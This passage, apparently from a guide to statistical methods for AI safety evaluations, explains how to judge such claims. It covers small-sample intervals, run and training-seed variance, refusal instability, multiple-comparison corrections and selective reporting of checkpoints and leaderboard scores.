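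*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise about a dangerous virus in which ten novices used the model Beam and ten used another model, Kimi K3. The developers acknowledge that the result was not statistically significant and that there was a large outlier, but conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". With ten people in each group, the difference in average scores would need to be about 1.25 standard deviations (2.80 × √(2/10)) for an 80% chance of detecting it. With a difference that large, the average person in the better group would beat roughly 90% of the other group. Both groups also used a model, so comparing them can't show how much either model adds to an ordinary internet search.

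*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better trial, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. The main outcome was completing three tasks that model the core steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

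The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and are unlikely to have tripled their success on a typical task. It would be wrong to cite the trial as proof that the models gave no help.

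#### Stating the claim with a margin

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims safety. Drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. Before the study, the tester sets a margin, which is the largest tolerable increase in harm. The claim holds only if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of that margin. A small study fails because its interval is wide, and a safety test should fail when there is little evidence. An equivalence test works the same way but requires the interval to stay within a margin on both sides.

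Hong and colleagues designed their trial to test whether language models improve performance, not whether any improvement stays below a set margin. If they had set the margin at a doubling of the success rate, their result would not have met it, because the upper limit of 2.62 is above 2. If the success rate were 6.6% in both groups, a trial would need about 460 people per group, six times as many as they had, for 80% power to show that language models less than double the rate.

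The developer in the invented report could also use a margin. With a correlation of 0.25 between wordings of the same scenario, the interval for the reduction in compliance ran from −1.5 to 9.5 points. If the developer had named a margin of 2 points in advance, this interval would support the claim that the new model is at most 2 points worse. With a correlation of 0.74, the interval starts at −3.7 points and doesn't support that claim. For a new study of two equally safe models that disagree on 8% of prompts, a 2-point margin requires 2.80² × 0.08/0.02², or about 1,570 independent prompts. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of prompts needed.

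Choosing the margin is difficult. Hong and colleagues note that experts don't agree on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful, and a developer who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always choose one that the result will meet. Still, reviewers can dispute a stated margin, whereas "no significant difference" leaves out how much extra harm the study could have missed.

### Intervals for small tests

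The sample-size formulas above and the textbook interval both rely on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few items. In a 2025 ICML paper, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 200 tests at each rate for each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On a real test with 20 questions about using software tools, some of these intervals extended beyond the possible range of scores. The clustered version of the formula also gave intervals that were too narrow in these small simulated tests, so a reviewer should treat the clustered intervals in the invented report as somewhat too narrow.

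Many testers instead use the bootstrap, here resampling single items rather than whole clusters, but it can't add information that the sample lacks. If a model fails none of 30 items, every resampled set also has no failures, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as the textbook interval does. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared the common methods on tests of 15 to 100 items, using simulated data and samples from real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case, and for paired yes-or-no results none reached 95% coverage even at 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against using them for tests with fewer than 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, reached 95% coverage on graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the number of items grew.

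Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues on the Wilson interval for a single model's rate, but not on the best interval for comparing two models tested on the same items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of possible success rates and correlations and gives more weight to those that fit the results. Arawjo found that an interval by Bonett and Price was better in the worst cases, produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. It is the ordinary paired interval with one added to each of the two disagreement counts and two added to the number of items. For the invented report, the 12 and 4 disagreements become 13 and 5, and the 200 prompts become 202. The interval for the gap moves from 0.1 to 7.9 points to −0.1 to 8.0, so the improvement is no longer significant, even before correcting for clusters.

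Arawjo's evidence on this point is more persuasive. Bowyer and colleagues tested their paired method on data simulated from the kind of model it assumes, which gave it an advantage, and their main-text comparison omits the Bonett–Price interval. Arawjo included real results and deliberately awkward cases. But the simulations of paired intervals used only 300 repetitions each, so an estimated coverage of 95% could easily be off by a percentage point or two. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. A likely reason is that it uses a fixed set of 10,000 random guesses, and fewer of them fit the data as the number of items grows. The Bayesian method does give the probability that one model is better than the other, which many readers wrongly take a p-value to be. Bonett–Price is the better choice for a reviewer with a calculator and the two counts of disagreements.

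### A large test with few hard items

A test with hundreds of items can still have too few of the kind an estimate depends on. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that the interval should be taken seriously. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks that take 8 hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, and the intervals for recent models became much narrower.

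Models then improved until the new suite was too easy for them as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and explains that the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks and the model was close to solving all of it. A claim that the model is still below some dangerous level depends on the upper end of that interval. If a company's safety policy had set the limit at 40 hours, the 12-hour estimate would have been well below it, but the data could not have ruled out that the model exceeded the limit.

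METR (2026) also recalculated the horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The horizon changed by 5 to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a group of five tasks on which the model did very well. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter, and considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

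The published intervals include that uncertainty but treat the human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. METR builds its intervals with a bootstrap. Arawjo's results don't directly discredit that choice, because Arawjo tested simple averages on fewer than 100 items, while METR fits curves to hundreds.

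By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite. To remedy this, METR's November update added some tasks that take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

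### What twenty expert-written items can show

Writing more test items is expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 each. An unpaired comparison of 10% with 6% needs 720 different items for each model, or 1,440 in all, which would cost about $5.6 million at that price. Tests of dangerous capabilities often need specialists too, and some teams can afford only 20 items.

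Twenty items are enough to show that a problem exists. One confirmed harmful answer disproves the claim that a model never gives one, and if the true rate is 10%, 20 independent trials have an 88% chance of producing at least one. Twenty items can also show that a failure is common. If an attack succeeds on all 20, its true success rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound.

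A 20-item test can also detect large differences between models. If two models disagree on six of the 20 items and the new one is safer on all six, the exact test gives p = 0.03. But if the models agree on every item, the Bonett–Price interval for the gap extends about 12.6 points in either direction, so a tester can't conclude that they are equally safe. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items, a cut-off that Arawjo loosely based on the simulations.

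Testers can also get more information from each expensive item by recording how far the model or person got, not only whether they succeeded. The steps Hong and colleagues recorded suggested a benefit that the nine completions could not show. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used only 57 novices, ten of whom worked through many written and multiple-choice questions over two months. According to the list of past trials, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with language models, an effect large enough to detect with so few people. But these tasks were done on a computer, and Hong and colleagues found no comparable increase in the laboratory.

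## Measuring how much the result changes between runs and training seeds

The developer in the invented report trained the new model once and sent each prompt once to each model. Repeating either step could have given a different compliance rate. Researchers use the term "seed variance" for at least three kinds of variation, and each affects different claims.

| What the tester repeats | Why the result changes | What claim it affects |
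|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with random sampling | The model picks each next word partly at random | How one released model behaves |
| The prompt, at temperature zero | Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together | How one released model behaves, and whether others can reproduce the score |
| The training, with a new seed | Training produces a different model | Whether a training method works |

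Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one.

When an evaluation is used to show that a new safety training method makes models safer, each trained model counts as one sample, so a single training run gives a sample size of one. Additional training runs are irrelevant to the claim that a new model is safer than an old one, because that claim is only about those two existing models.

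### Several answers to each prompt

Suppose the model complies with prompt i with probability pᵢ. If a tester grades K independent answers and averages them, the average varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. Write W for the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all prompts, which is the within-item variance. The probabilities also differ from prompt to prompt, and their variance is the between-item variance, B. The two parts add, and averaging over n independent prompts divides the total by n:

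variance of the score = (B + W/K)/n

For example, the new model might comply half the time with 24 of the 200 prompts and never with the other 176. Its average compliance rate is 6%, W is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.030, and B is 0.12 × 0.5² − 0.06² = 0.0264.

| Answers per prompt (K) | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.21 |
| Unlimited | 1.15 |

The standard error can never fall below 1.15 points, because repeating the same 200 prompts gives no information about other prompts.

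The standard error in the first row matches the textbook one calculated from the totals, since B + W = 0.0564 = 0.06 × 0.94. An interval based on one answer per prompt therefore already includes the randomness of the answers, so using a single run is no reason to reject a report. But you can't tell from a single run how much of the variance is B and how much is W. A model that always complied with 12 prompts and never with the rest would also score 6%, but W would be zero and repeat runs wouldn't narrow the interval.

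One more run gives a rough estimate of W. Two answers to the same prompt have different results with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so W is about half the share of prompts whose result changes between the runs. If 12 of the 200 changed, the estimate would be 0.030.

With more answers per prompt, a tester can estimate B, the between-prompt variance, from the variance of the prompts' averages, but has to subtract W/K, the answer noise that remains after averaging. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested this on a comparison of two models on mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without the subtraction, the estimate of B was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 problems.

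### Two mistakes with repeated runs

Five answers to each of 200 prompts make 1,000 rows of data. Treating the rows as independent gives a standard error of √(0.0564/1,000), or 0.75 percentage points, when the correct figure is 1.27. With 50 answers per prompt, the same mistake would give 0.24 points instead of 1.16. Anthropic recommends averaging the scores for each prompt first and then calculating the standard error from those averages. The evaluation software Inspect does this automatically.

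The opposite mistake is to use only the spread between whole runs. In the example, the scores of whole runs would have a standard deviation of √(0.030/200), or 1.22 points, and the mean of five runs would have a standard error of 0.55 points. A report of "6% ± 0.5 over five runs" would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so it would support only the narrower claim about these 200 prompts. Wang criticises the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for using confidence intervals of this kind.

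A few whole-run scores also give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the results for each question.

### More answers or more prompts

With 1,000 answers in total, the standard error is 1.27 points if they come from 200 prompts answered five times each, and 0.75 points if they come from 1,000 independent prompts. If a new prompt costs no more than another answer to an existing one, the tester should add prompts, because that reduces both the variance between prompts and the variance between answers to the same prompt.

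Repeats are worth buying when prompts are expensive. Suppose that writing a prompt costs c times as much as generating and grading one answer. The cost of the test is then proportional to n(c + K), and the variance for a given budget is smallest when

K = √(c × W/B)

With the values above, the best K is about 1 when a prompt costs the same as an answer and about 11 when it costs a hundred times as much.

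Repeating each question often helps more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Difficulty that the models share cancels out of the difference between their scores, but the randomness in their answers doesn't. Wang compared pairs of models across many benchmarks, using millions of graded answers, and found that the variance of the difference within questions (W) usually exceeded the variance between questions (B). On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result with one answer per problem from each model and no pairing. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang only measured whether answers were correct, so the balance could be different for refusals.

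In the invented report, if the clustering is as strong as the earlier example assumed, the interval for the 4-point gap would include zero however many answers the developer collected from the same 40 scenarios. With a correlation of 0.25 between wordings, differences between scenarios account for 0.25 × 0.0784 = 0.0196 of the variance in the paired difference. The standard error would therefore stay above √(0.0196/40), or 2.2 points.

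Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. On another programming test, Wang found that most of the variance came from randomness in the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Repeated runs could therefore remove less of the variance at the lower temperature. Lowering the temperature may also change the compliance rate, so a developer should test at the temperature that users will get.

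### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language model services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites the lab's finding that the main cause is software that changes the order of its calculations depending on how many requests it handles together.

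When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" was more likely than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more likely in another (46.65% to 46.64%), so the two answers continued from different words.

One experiment tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Both figures are for a common 16-bit number format, and with 32-bit numbers the variation almost disappeared.

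*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on words whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Firm refusals should therefore be fairly stable, while borderline ones could change with the hardware.

Testers who run the model themselves can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes answers repeatable, even above temperature zero, but slows inference by about 34% on average. This helps an auditor reproduce a score, but it doesn't make the score more precise, because the tester still has only one of the answers the model could have given.

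### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and an LLM judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 answers.

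Among answers generated at the same temperature, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped at temperature zero and 13% to 24% at 1.0. Some of the flips came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, yet the judge labeled those answers inconsistently for nine of the prompts. Using three labels instead of two also added flips. Across all models and temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels, but only 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal and 17.8% when it counted as compliance.

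These flip rates depend heavily on the number of answers per prompt. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, two answers will differ about 10% of the time, but a set of 20 will contain a flip about 64% of the time. A reviewer therefore can't compare flip rates from studies that collected different numbers of answers per prompt, but can still compare W.

Larsen also reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 90.3% of the time. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the single answer was one of the five. The error in the model's overall compliance rate would be smaller than 10 points, since flips in opposite directions partly cancel. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which is good advice for deciding whether a particular prompt is dangerous, but a tester estimating an overall rate may do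 better to test more prompts instead. A majority vote can also hide risk, because it counts a prompt as safe if the model complies two times in five, while an average rate includes those two answers.

The instability varied widely by category of harm. In the same Llama model, 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A developer can't assume that W from one category applies to another.

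### Agents vary more

An agent's early choices affect every later step, so small differences can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by one model to fix the same software bug at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and succeeded. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications.

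Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the gap. They calculate that, with the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement.

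Those counts apply only to the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error for one run, including the choice of tasks, is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. The choice of tasks therefore contributes about √(2.1² − 1.5²) = 1.5 points, which more runs would not reduce.

The average also doesn't show how much a user could gain by trying again. The same agent solved an estimated 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. For a dangerous capability, the first figure may be the relevant one, because someone who meant harm could retry.

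In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks, with 432 configurations per task and five runs of each. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. A reviewer should ask how a report counts unfinished runs, since leaving them out can change the score.

Even among finished runs that made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Averaging five runs raises the share of variance that reflects real differences between configurations from 46% to about 81%. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that five runs are enough on average to tell configurations apart, but the interval for any one configuration remains wide. Neither of these studies measured harmful behaviour, but dangerous-capability tests often use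 similarly long tasks, so testers should expect comparable variation until repeated runs show otherwise.

### Training the model again

To support a claim about a training method, a developer has to train several models and treat each model's score as one data point. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the method's average is

mean ± 4.30 × s/√3, or about mean ± 2.5s

where s is the standard deviation of the three scores. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

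| Training seeds | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | mean ± 9.0s |
| 3 | mean ± 2.5s |
| 5 | mean ± 1.2s |
| 10 | mean ± 0.7s |

Suppose the developer trained the new model three times and got compliance rates of 4%, 6% and 8%. The mean is 6%, the standard deviation is 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 11%, which includes the old model's 10%. If the old model had also been trained with three seeds and had the same spread, the means would have to differ by about 4.5 points for the difference to be significant.

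Adding more prompts would not narrow this interval much, if at all, because a training seed can shift the model's answers to many prompts in the same direction. The formula for K answers doesn't apply when K counts trained models, because it assumes separate random choices for each prompt. The interval applies only to the prompts in the test, since all three models answered the same ones.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on an unusually large scale in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 sets of pretraining data (the text a model first learns from), then gave every resulting model the same safety training with two seeds. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

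With over 64,000 answers per model, random sampling could add at most about 0.2 points of noise to a model's average. But one model's non-refusal rate, used as an estimate for its pretraining data, had a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model trained on each, they got the opposite ranking to the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

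The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, all with wide intervals. A developer who repeats only the cheaper safety training would therefore miss much of the variation. These percentages may not hold for larger models. The judge also often missed refusals, which inflated the non-refusal rates.

The seed used for fine-tuning can also affect safety results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, with five seeds per setup, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Part of that range came from random sampling of the answers. Fine-tuning increased the harmfulness scores in every setup, so that finding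 did not depend on the choice of seed.

Recording the seed doesn't guarantee that another team can recreate the model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites earlier work in which nondeterministic software and hardware alone caused about as much variation in training as changing the seed did.

### When only one run was affordable

A reviewer should first check whether the claim is about one trained model or the training method. Results from one trained model can support the claim that it complied less often, provided the interval for the difference excludes zero. To claim that the training method reduces compliance, the developer also needs other evidence of how much results vary between seeds.

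*DACE* (2026), a paper on safety training, is a good example of how to disclose the number of runs behind each result. It reports three training seeds for one model, labels its other tables as single-run, and treats small differences in harmless compliance and instruction following as noise. Its main safety gains were ten to a hundred times as large as the spread between seeds, so even three seeds are persuasive.

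*SHARD* (2026), which presents another safety-training method, did not retrain every model with several seeds because that was too expensive. Instead, it kept two trained models fixed and generated five answers to each of 50 prompts. The paper acknowledges that this measures sampling variation and is no substitute for retraining. A developer with a small budget can do the same on a random subset of prompts for far less than the cost of another training run.

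For a single evaluation run, the reviewer should ask for the item-level data, the temperature, the number of answers per prompt and the exact model version. If the developer ran the model directly, the numerical precision, hardware and batch size also matter. The developer should also state whether this was the only run or one chosen from several. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a reporting standard for software engineering, requires the number of runs and the sampling procedure alongside the confidence interval. When the budget is limited, it suggests sampling until the interval reaches a width set in advance or the money runs out.

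In the invented report, the most useful small addition would be a second answer from each model to each of the 200 prompts. This would require 400 more answers and show how many results change between runs. If the developer can't collect even those, it can still calculate an interval for these two models from the single run, but the report should state that nobody has measured the variation between runs.

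## Counting the comparisons and attempts behind a reported result

The developer in the invented report split the prompts into 20 categories of harm and reported the best of 8 checkpoints. Each additional category or checkpoint makes a good result more likely to appear by chance. Suppose the two models are equally safe in every category and the developer tests each category at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference, so if the tests are independent, the probability that all 20 find no difference is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate, and here it is about 64%.

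The family-wise error rate is usually lower when the tests share data. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. If the tests of the six pairs were independent, the rate would be 26%. The simulated rate was 19% because the pairs have models in common, but that is still almost four times the intended 5%. In the comparison of six real models, only three of the five significant differences remained significant after correction.

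The categories in the invented report contain different prompts, but only ten each. An exact test on ten prompts needs at least six disagreements in favour of the same model to reach p < 0.05. If the prompts were independent, false positives would be much rarer than the 64% figure suggests, and the tests would also miss most real differences. But each category consists of two scenarios in five wordings each, which makes false positives more likely. If all five wordings of one scenario change together, the split is 5 to 0, which the mid-p test counts as significant (p = 0.03). A striking result in one category of this report is therefore a reason to test that category again before treating the result as a finding.

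### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose a developer compares two models on six categories from a much larger test and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Without correction, five of the six are below 0.05. Each correction for multiple comparisons replaces 0.05 with stricter limits.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
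| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Findings | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni's method divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, here six, and only the first p-value falls below the result. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of each test's false positive probability, which is 6 × 0.05/6 = 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

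Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests left, including the current one. The first p-value is below 0.05/6 and the second is below 0.05/5, but the third is above 0.05/4, so the method stops with two findings. Holm gives the same family-wise guarantee as Bonferroni. If k categories have no real difference, at least k tests are left when the method reaches the first of them, so its threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false positive therefore requires one of k p-values to fall below 0.05/k, which has a probability of at most 5%. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so a tester who only needs p-values has little reason to use Bonferroni.

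The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the findings. With six p-values, the limit for the i-th smallest is 0.05 × i/6. The tester finds the largest p-value within its limit, here 0.031, and counts it and every smaller one as significant. That includes 0.028, even though it is above its own limit.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones, but only as an average over many studies. *Incoherent Values* (2026), which tests whether models' preferences are consistent, treats it as a limit on the number of false findings expected in a given list. That is too strong, because if no real differences exist, every finding on the list is false.

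Many papers print adjusted p-values instead, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's method goes from the smallest p-value to the largest, multiplies each by the number of tests left, and raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The six values become 0.024, 0.045, 0.112, 0.112, 0.112 and 0.300. Repeated values are normal, and when *evalci* ranked nine models on one benchmark, three of the eight gaps between neighbours had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. The library corrected for all 36 pairs, not only the eight it displayed, because unreported comparisons also count.

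The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can decide the outcome. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one of seven candidate rules had a p-value of 0.0397. It failed under Bonferroni, where the limit was 0.0071, but passed under Holm, where the limit was 0.05 because the other six rules had already passed. Changing the correction therefore changed which rule was selected, using the same data. A developer should name the correction in advance, together with the test.

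### Release decisions and exploration

When a developer claims a model is safe to release, family-wise control is the better choice, because a single false claim may lead to the release of a dangerous model. Drug approval has the same problem. *Multiple Testing Problems in Pharmaceutical Statistics* (2010) warns that uncorrected tests can make it easy for an ineffective treatment to be approved, and advises trials to control the error rate at a level set in advance. Benjamini–Hochberg suits exploration, such as choosing which of 200 behaviours to investigate further, where a false lead only wastes some work.

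Some release rules need no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose a model must pass a separate non-inferiority test, at the 5% level, in each of 20 categories. If the model is too dangerous in one category, it can be released only if it passes that category's test by chance, and the probability of that is at most 5% however many other tests there are. The drawback is that a safe model can easily fail one of the 20 tests by bad luck.

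When several models answer the same items, the comparisons between them are strongly correlated, so Holm and Bonferroni are stricter than necessary. Arawjo simulated eleven correction methods with 3 to 20 models and recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for tests with at least 30 items. It resamples the data to estimate how large the biggest difference between any two models tends to be by chance, and uses this to set the thresholds for significance. For smaller tests, or if any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a version of Holm that rules out impossible combinations. For example, if two of three models differ, the third can equal at most one of them. For confidence intervals that should all be correct at once, Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction. For 95% confidence that all 20 intervals are correct, each would have a confidence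 level of 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%.

Arawjo's two recommended procedures do only slightly better than Holm. With simulated yes-or-no results, both separated the best model from all the others 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Holm. A reviewer with only a spreadsheet therefore loses little by using Holm. Holm is enough for comparing two models on 20 categories with no prompts in common, as in the invented report.

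### The case against correcting

Correction makes real differences, including real dangers, harder to detect. Suppose an evaluation has 80% power to detect that a new model is worse in one category. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, its power falls to 41%, and restoring it would take 1.9 times as many prompts in every category. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates a factor of 2.1 for 40 pairs of models on a leaderboard. After correction, 16 of the 17 pairs 5 to 15 points apart remained distinguishable, but among the ten pairs 2 to 5 points apart, the number that could not be distinguished rose from four to six. The 4-point gap in the invented report is in that smaller range.

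A developer could use correction to hide a problem. Adding 80 harmless categories to the 20 would reduce the Bonferroni limit from 0.0025 to 0.0005, so a worrying result in one of the original categories might no longer count as significant.

The usual solution is to name one main outcome before the test, judge it at the full 5% level, and report every other comparison as secondary. Under TGA's *multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), a guideline on the website of Australia's medicines regulator, this approach raises no multiplicity concern when the researchers have defined the primary variables in advance and declared all the secondary ones supportive. In the invented report, the main outcome would be the overall compliance rate, and a table would give the results for all 20 categories with their intervals.

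This works well for claims of improvement. It is riskier for detecting harm, because an overall rate can fall while the model gets much worse in one rare and severe category. A developer with a particular danger in mind should make it a second main outcome and split the 5% between the two. For the remaining categories, the developer can skip the correction and use new prompts to retest any category that shows significant harm. If the models were equally safe in all 20 categories, the first round would flag one on average, and the retest would wrongly confirm it at most one time in 20.

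### The best of eight checkpoints

Readers can count the categories in a report but not the checkpoints that the developer tested and left out. If all the checkpoints tested were equally safe, their compliance rates would differ only by chance. If the developer then reported the lowest of 8 rates, and their errors were independent and normally distributed, that rate would be on average 1.42 standard errors too low. For the new model, whose standard error is 1.68 points, that is about 2.4 points.

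| Equally safe checkpoints tested | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.2 |

Adding 2.4 points to the reported 6% gives 8.4%, which reduces the headline claim from "40% safer" to "16% safer". With 100 checkpoints, luck could account for the entire gap.

The errors probably aren't independent, because all the checkpoints answered the same prompts. An easy set of prompts lowers every checkpoint's rate, so it doesn't help one stand out. If the checkpoints differed only through the random sampling of answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of 1.22 points in the earlier example, and the best of 8 would beat their average by about 1.7 points. The checkpoints may also differ in actual safety, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. The developer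 can check this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its rate on another. If the developer can't afford a second set, the report should at least give all eight rates.

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the organisers let a few providers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

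To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 95% intervals for the identical copies extended about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. With intervals that wide, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points above its true level by chance.

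In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the versions can differ in quality, so part of the simulated gain would be a real improvement. The size of that gain is also unclear, because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in its summary of findings but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's private versions, so their data can't show how much Meta gained. They disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They recommend that the organisers publish every score, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each provider to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three.

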